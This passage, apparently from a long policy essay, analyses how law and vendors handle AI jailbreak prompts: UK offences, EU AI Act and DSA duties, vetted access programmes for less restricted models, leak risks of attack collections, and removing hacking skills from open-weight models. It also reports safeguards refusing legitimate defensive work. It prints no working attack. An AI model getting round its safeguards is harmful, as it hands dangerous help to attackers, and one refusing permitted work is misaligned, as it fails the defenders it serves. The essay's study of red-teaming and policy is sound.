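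The Act does not mention prompts, but that definition seems wide enough to include a prompt written to make a model produce such images. The prosecution would not have to prove that anyone had used the prompt or that the defendant wanted anyone to. It is less clear that the offence covers a general jailbreak that removes all of a model's safeguards, because its author may not have made it to produce abuse images. A person who adapted the same text for that purpose would have a much weaker case.

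Section 75 extends the older offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to advice or guidance about creating such images. This would cover a forum post that explains how to get past an image model's filters for that purpose, even if the post contained no ready-made prompt. Sections 73, 74 and 76 contain similar provisions for Northern Ireland and Scotland. Lawtons, a law firm, says it is a separate offence to make or supply "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images.

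None of the child abuse provisions seems to have taken effect quickly. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026 as the date the whole Act took effect, but in August the official text still marked sections 72 to 82 as not in force. Until ministers bring those sections into force, prosecutors have to rely on older offences.

A person charged with possessing an image-generator can argue that they did not know or suspect what it was, that someone sent it unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety researcher might succeed with the last argument, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. The defence to the manuals offence is broader, since it covers any legitimate reason for possession.

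Parliament therefore added a way to get permission beforehand. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a "Technology Testing Defence", under which the Secretary of State can allow relevant organisations to possess image-generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do. This gives authorised testers a certainty that no American researcher has under section 1201. Everyone else must still rely on the ordinary defences, so an independent researcher who finds such a prompt would be wise to report it without keeping a copy.

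Hosts do not have to search for these prompts. A service that stores a user's post commits no offence if it did not know what the post contained and promptly removes it, or disables access to it, on finding out. Section 77 makes it an offence to run or moderate a service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years. This does not cover a moderator who simply overlooks a post.

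These offences show that a legislature can define dangerous instructions narrowly enough to exclude most jailbreaks. Creating a child sexual abuse image is illegal whoever does it, so almost nobody outside law enforcement and safety testing has a good reason to own a tool for it. The approach would be harder to apply to weapons or hacking, because chemists, doctors and security engineers have good reasons to ask a model questions that would also interest an attacker. If Parliament extended it to chemical and biological weapons, it should punish publication but not possession, because defenders need to keep prompts for testing.

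Two older British laws may already cover some jailbreak prompts. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article, including electronic data, believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A prompt that gets a model to write break-in tools could be such an article. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. This covers a screenshot of bomb-making instructions more clearly than the prompt that produced them. Neither offence appears to have been tested on a jailbreak.

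### What the EU asks of vendors

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the companies that make models and does not make it an offence to share a jailbreak. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to pose if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not require them to make their models perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches in August 2026.

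The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks, with jailbreaking as a named example. They also agree to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, and to keep giving such evaluators access after release. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments.

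For people who find jailbreaks, the most valuable part of the code is its ban on retaliation. A company may not sue or ban the independent evaluators it works with because of their tests or what they publish, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, including using the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

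The indefinite NDAs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties don't necessarily conflict with the code, because a bounty participant may not count as an evaluator under it, and a vendor could often argue that publishing details of a CBRN jailbreak would increase the risk. But both companies have accepted in principle that 30 business days is normally long enough to keep an evaluator's findings from the public, which makes it harder for them to justify keeping bounty findings secret permanently.

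### What the EU asks of hosts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs hosts in the EU. It relies on other EU laws and the laws of member states to define illegal content. A host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, but it has no general duty to monitor what users post. If a prompt breaks no other law, the DSA does not require the host to remove it, even if a vendor complains.

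The law may restrict text posted with a jailbreak prompt even if it doesn't restrict the prompt itself. A 2021 EU regulation lets national authorities order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour, and the definition includes instructions for making explosives or other weapons for terrorist purposes. A post that combined a jailbreak with the model's bomb-making answer could qualify if it served such a purpose. The regulation exempts material shared for education, journalism or research.

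Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have a broader duty to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to public security and public health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. If working jailbreaks for weapons information spread widely on X, which is one of these platforms, X could have to consider showing them to fewer people or acting faster on reports, even if the posts were lawful. The duty concerns the design of the whole service, so it would not give a vendor the right to have a particular post removed.

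The DSA also protects users whose posts are removed. A host that removes content under its own terms must tell an affected user in the EU which term the content broke and why, and how to challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also provide an appeals system, and their users can take disputes to an independent body. Unless Reddit told European users more in private, its brief notice on r/ChatGPTJailbreak gave little of the explanation the DSA requires.

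## Vetted access to attack collections and to less restricted models

Publishing a jailbreak prompt is usually lawful, and hosts can keep only a few of these prompts hidden for long. Another approach is to control access to attack collections and to less restricted models. People who hold a collection of working attacks can show it only to readers they have vetted. A vendor can also give vetted defenders a model with fewer safeguards, so that they don't need a jailbreak for legitimate security work.

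Sharing an attack collection is riskier than giving access to a model hosted on the vendor's computers, because nobody can take back a downloaded file. A vendor that gives model access to the wrong person can close the account.

### Restricted collections of attacks

Some collections are already restricted. MLCommons gives access to authorised auditors and researchers, *REPRO* gives it to vendors whose models it tested, and 0DIN sells early access to its customers. A vendor that has to fix its model has an obvious reason to see the attacks, while payment alone is much weaker evidence of a customer's good intentions.

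Applicants should state what they want to test, because few projects need the whole collection. Someone training a classifier to recognise malware requests, for example, doesn't need prompts about pathogens. The collection's maintainer then checks each applicant's identity and affiliation. A university could vouch for its students, as Longpre and co-authors suggested for protecting researchers' accounts.

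The terms of use can forbid readers to share the prompts, and can require them to report any loss and to delete their copies when the project ends. But someone who finds a leaked copy on a forum has not agreed to these terms.

Logs show who downloaded a collection, but not what they did with it. The keeper could give each reader a slightly different wording of the prompts to help trace a leak, though a careful leaker would rewrite them first. A safer option is for the keeper to hold the prompts on its own server, run them against classifiers that researchers submit, and return the scores. This works well for testing a defence, but not for studying why an attack succeeds.

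The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of readers. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the collection, whether through carelessness, theft or intent. With 25 readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With 75 readers it is about 53%, and with 200 it is about 87%.

Anyone who admits hundreds of readers should therefore expect a leak and try to limit the damage. The simplest way is to admit other readers only after vendors have trained their classifiers on the prompts. Waiting doesn't help with attacks on open-weight models, which may keep working indefinitely, so those attacks are the best candidates for staying on the server.

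### Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos

Vetted access to models addresses a problem that classifiers cannot solve alone. Penetration testers break into a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and a classifier usually can't tell from a request whether the user has that permission. Anthropic classes this work as "high-risk dual use" and said in July that Fable 5 would block such requests until the company had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

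Anthropic's response is to offer Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users, an arrangement it has kept in version 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one test of scientific work, a gap the company attributes to Fable's safeguards. Penetration testers would notice the difference between the models, though scientists might hardly notice it.

At first, few people could use the less restricted version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 200 in June. Anthropic has since opened applications much more widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2:

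- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. It is open only to organisations, for up to 75 users each.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

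An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a security firm can submit proof of a testing accreditation or of recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

Approval does not remove every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. It also leaves its biology safeguards in place, and life scientists have to apply to a separate programme.

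### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI runs its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* introduced two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity.

According to OpenAI, Blue now reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, even for organisations with Red. Daybreak is off by default, so approved users must turn it on before their requests get the looser treatment.

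| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier open to individual applicants | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| What individuals need | Paid plan and identity check | Paid plan, identity check, hardware security key and a supported region |
| Newest general model with looser safeguards for individuals | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Access for customers of an approved firm | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |
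| After a rejected application | Reapply after seven days | Another attempt, if the system offers one |

Both companies monitor approved users. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, and its verification programme normally requires human review of automated warnings. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the models without having their conversations kept, which leaves less evidence if an employee misuses them. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls, and its approval does not exempt users from data retention.

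### Appealing a refusal

A company may reject a defender's application, or its safeguards may block a defender's request after approval. When a request is blocked, OpenAI tells users to send its support staff the exact message, the request ID and a redacted description of the task. Anthropic advises approved users to check that their administrator has turned on access and that the work falls within their tier. It acknowledges that its safeguards will still block some permitted work.

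Rejected applicants have fewer options. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision that an individual is ineligible or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic recommends reapplying with stronger evidence. Both companies decide repeat applications themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated principles. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company promised "objective criteria and methods", including strong identity checks. Applicants can't tell whether OpenAI applied those criteria correctly if it won't say which one they failed. A technical fault in its checks has already forced OpenAI to remove some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue and ask them to verify again. Companies have good reason to keep their fraud detection secret, but they could still tell applicants whether the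 problem was their identity document, their evidence or the work they proposed.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers now have some access, but less than companies do. A bug bounty hunter can use Mythos 5.2 under Defense Access to confirm a flaw, but only organisations can join the tier that allows writing an exploit. A one-person company recently credited with finding a flaw might qualify, so the rule partly favours people who have registered a business over equally skilled people who haven't.

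Foreign researchers face a less predictable barrier. Anthropic's June expansion reached organisations in 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access. These are large institutions with close ties to the United States. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a foreign power company that wants Anthropic's highest tier must go through a review involving American officials. The June 2026 shutdown showed that the US government can cut off foreign users even after a vendor has approved them.

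Another objection is that vendors choose their own critics. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a researcher who depends on Mythos for paid work might hesitate to embarrass the company. These programmes also don't give researchers permission to test the safeguards. To study jailbreaks of Fable, a researcher has to attack the restricted model, and approval to use Mythos doesn't guarantee protection for doing so.

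Vendors also choose which outside evaluators get closer access. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. These evaluators can learn far more than a customer can, but Anthropic invited them. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. This would partly address the problem, but vendors could still avoid the harshest testers unless the agencies also assigned them.

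### Stolen and shared credentials

A stolen approved account may be more useful to an attacker than a good jailbreak prompt, because its safeguards are already looser and misuse is harder to tell apart from the owner's normal work. This is a realistic danger, since the Storm-2139 group used stolen API keys to access Microsoft's AI services.

Both companies have tightened their security accordingly. OpenAI required individual members to have a physical security key by 1 October 2026. The key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. It will stop allowing long-lived keys for Defense Access from 15 December.

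Sharing access is harder to prevent, because an approved employee can run a request for a friend. To discourage organisations from adding extra people, Anthropic suspends access in all their workspaces if they exceed the user limit for the two higher tiers. But Defense Access on a Team plan automatically applies to every user, including those who do no security work. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting small teams choose who gets access, as larger customers already can.

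### Moussouris' case for broad access

Moussouris thinks the restrictions slow defenders more than attackers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that the stricter safeguards diverted routine coding and debugging, the daily work of defence, to a weaker model. Attackers can use open-weight and foreign models instead. She compares the restrictions to American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which led browsers to ship with weak encryption that criminals could exploit. She would remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or greatly increase computing costs.

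She also predicted that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's October rules weaken this prediction, since even individuals can now apply for Defense Access and the company aims to decide within two days. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) supports her complaint about delay, reporting in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across leading models. A small hospital or charity may also have nobody with time to apply, manage the keys and use the model well.

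For organisations like these, a finished tool may be more useful than direct access. Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that customers on its Enterprise plans could scan their own code with Mythos 5 and get suggested patches. A scanner gives an attacker less freedom than an open-ended chat, though someone could still upload another company's code to look for flaws to exploit.

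The reply to Moussouris is that broader access lets in more attackers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the company acknowledges the extra risks of models with reduced safeguards but says defenders need them. If 1% of 10,000 applicants are attackers and the checks stop 90% of them, ten get in. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, 100 get in. Monitoring may catch some of them, but a single attacker could do serious damage first.

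How tightly to restrict a model, like how severe a jailbreak is, depends largely on whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies this test in its rules for Fable 5, which are meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Vendors should loosen restrictions as rival models catch up, and Moussouris is right that they should do so quickly.

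### Removing dangerous skills from an open-weight model

Vetted access cannot control an open-weight model after release, but the developer can try to make the model less capable of causing harm even if someone jailbreaks it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026.

Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

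| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that these are Moonshot's own figures. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and it lost only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at its main job. The test also used known flaws, so it doesn't show how far the removal reduced the model's ability to find new ones.

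Unlike a classifier, data removal affects every downloaded copy of the model, and nobody can restore the missing skill just by deleting a filter or pasting in a prompt. Someone with enough computing power could still restore it by training the model on security material. Defenders lose the same skill as attackers, although Moonshot could offer the stronger version to vetted users on its own servers.

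Misusing Kimi K3.1 Pro may not require a jailbreak. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined its predecessor, K3, shortly before K3's weights were due for release. According to Forkast, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and it completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If K3.1 Pro's safeguards also fail to stop such attempts, hiding jailbreak prompts will do little to prevent its misuse.

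### Delaying release

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, because they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This is separate from the company's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. While the pause lasts, a leaked prompt can't give the public access to the new models' abilities. The pause doesn't stop prompts that work on models already released, and competitors can still release models as capable as the ones Anthropic is withholding.

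An open-weight developer can also delay release. Better classifiers would not be a good reason to end the delay, since users can run the model without them. It would make more sense to wait until the model adds little to what attackers can already get elsewhere. Moonshot used a version of this test, arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison understates the risk if the closed models have strong safeguards, because attackers who can't get dangerous help from them gain more from an unrestricted open model.

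Even a short delay in releasing a model's weights can help if defenders get access first. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The partners could use that time to find and patch flaws before attackers had the model. However, two weeks is very little time to fix software that customers must update themselves.

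Delays by closed vendors also give defenders a limited head start. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, vetted defenders have only a few months to use each new ability before attackers can download an open model with similar abilities.
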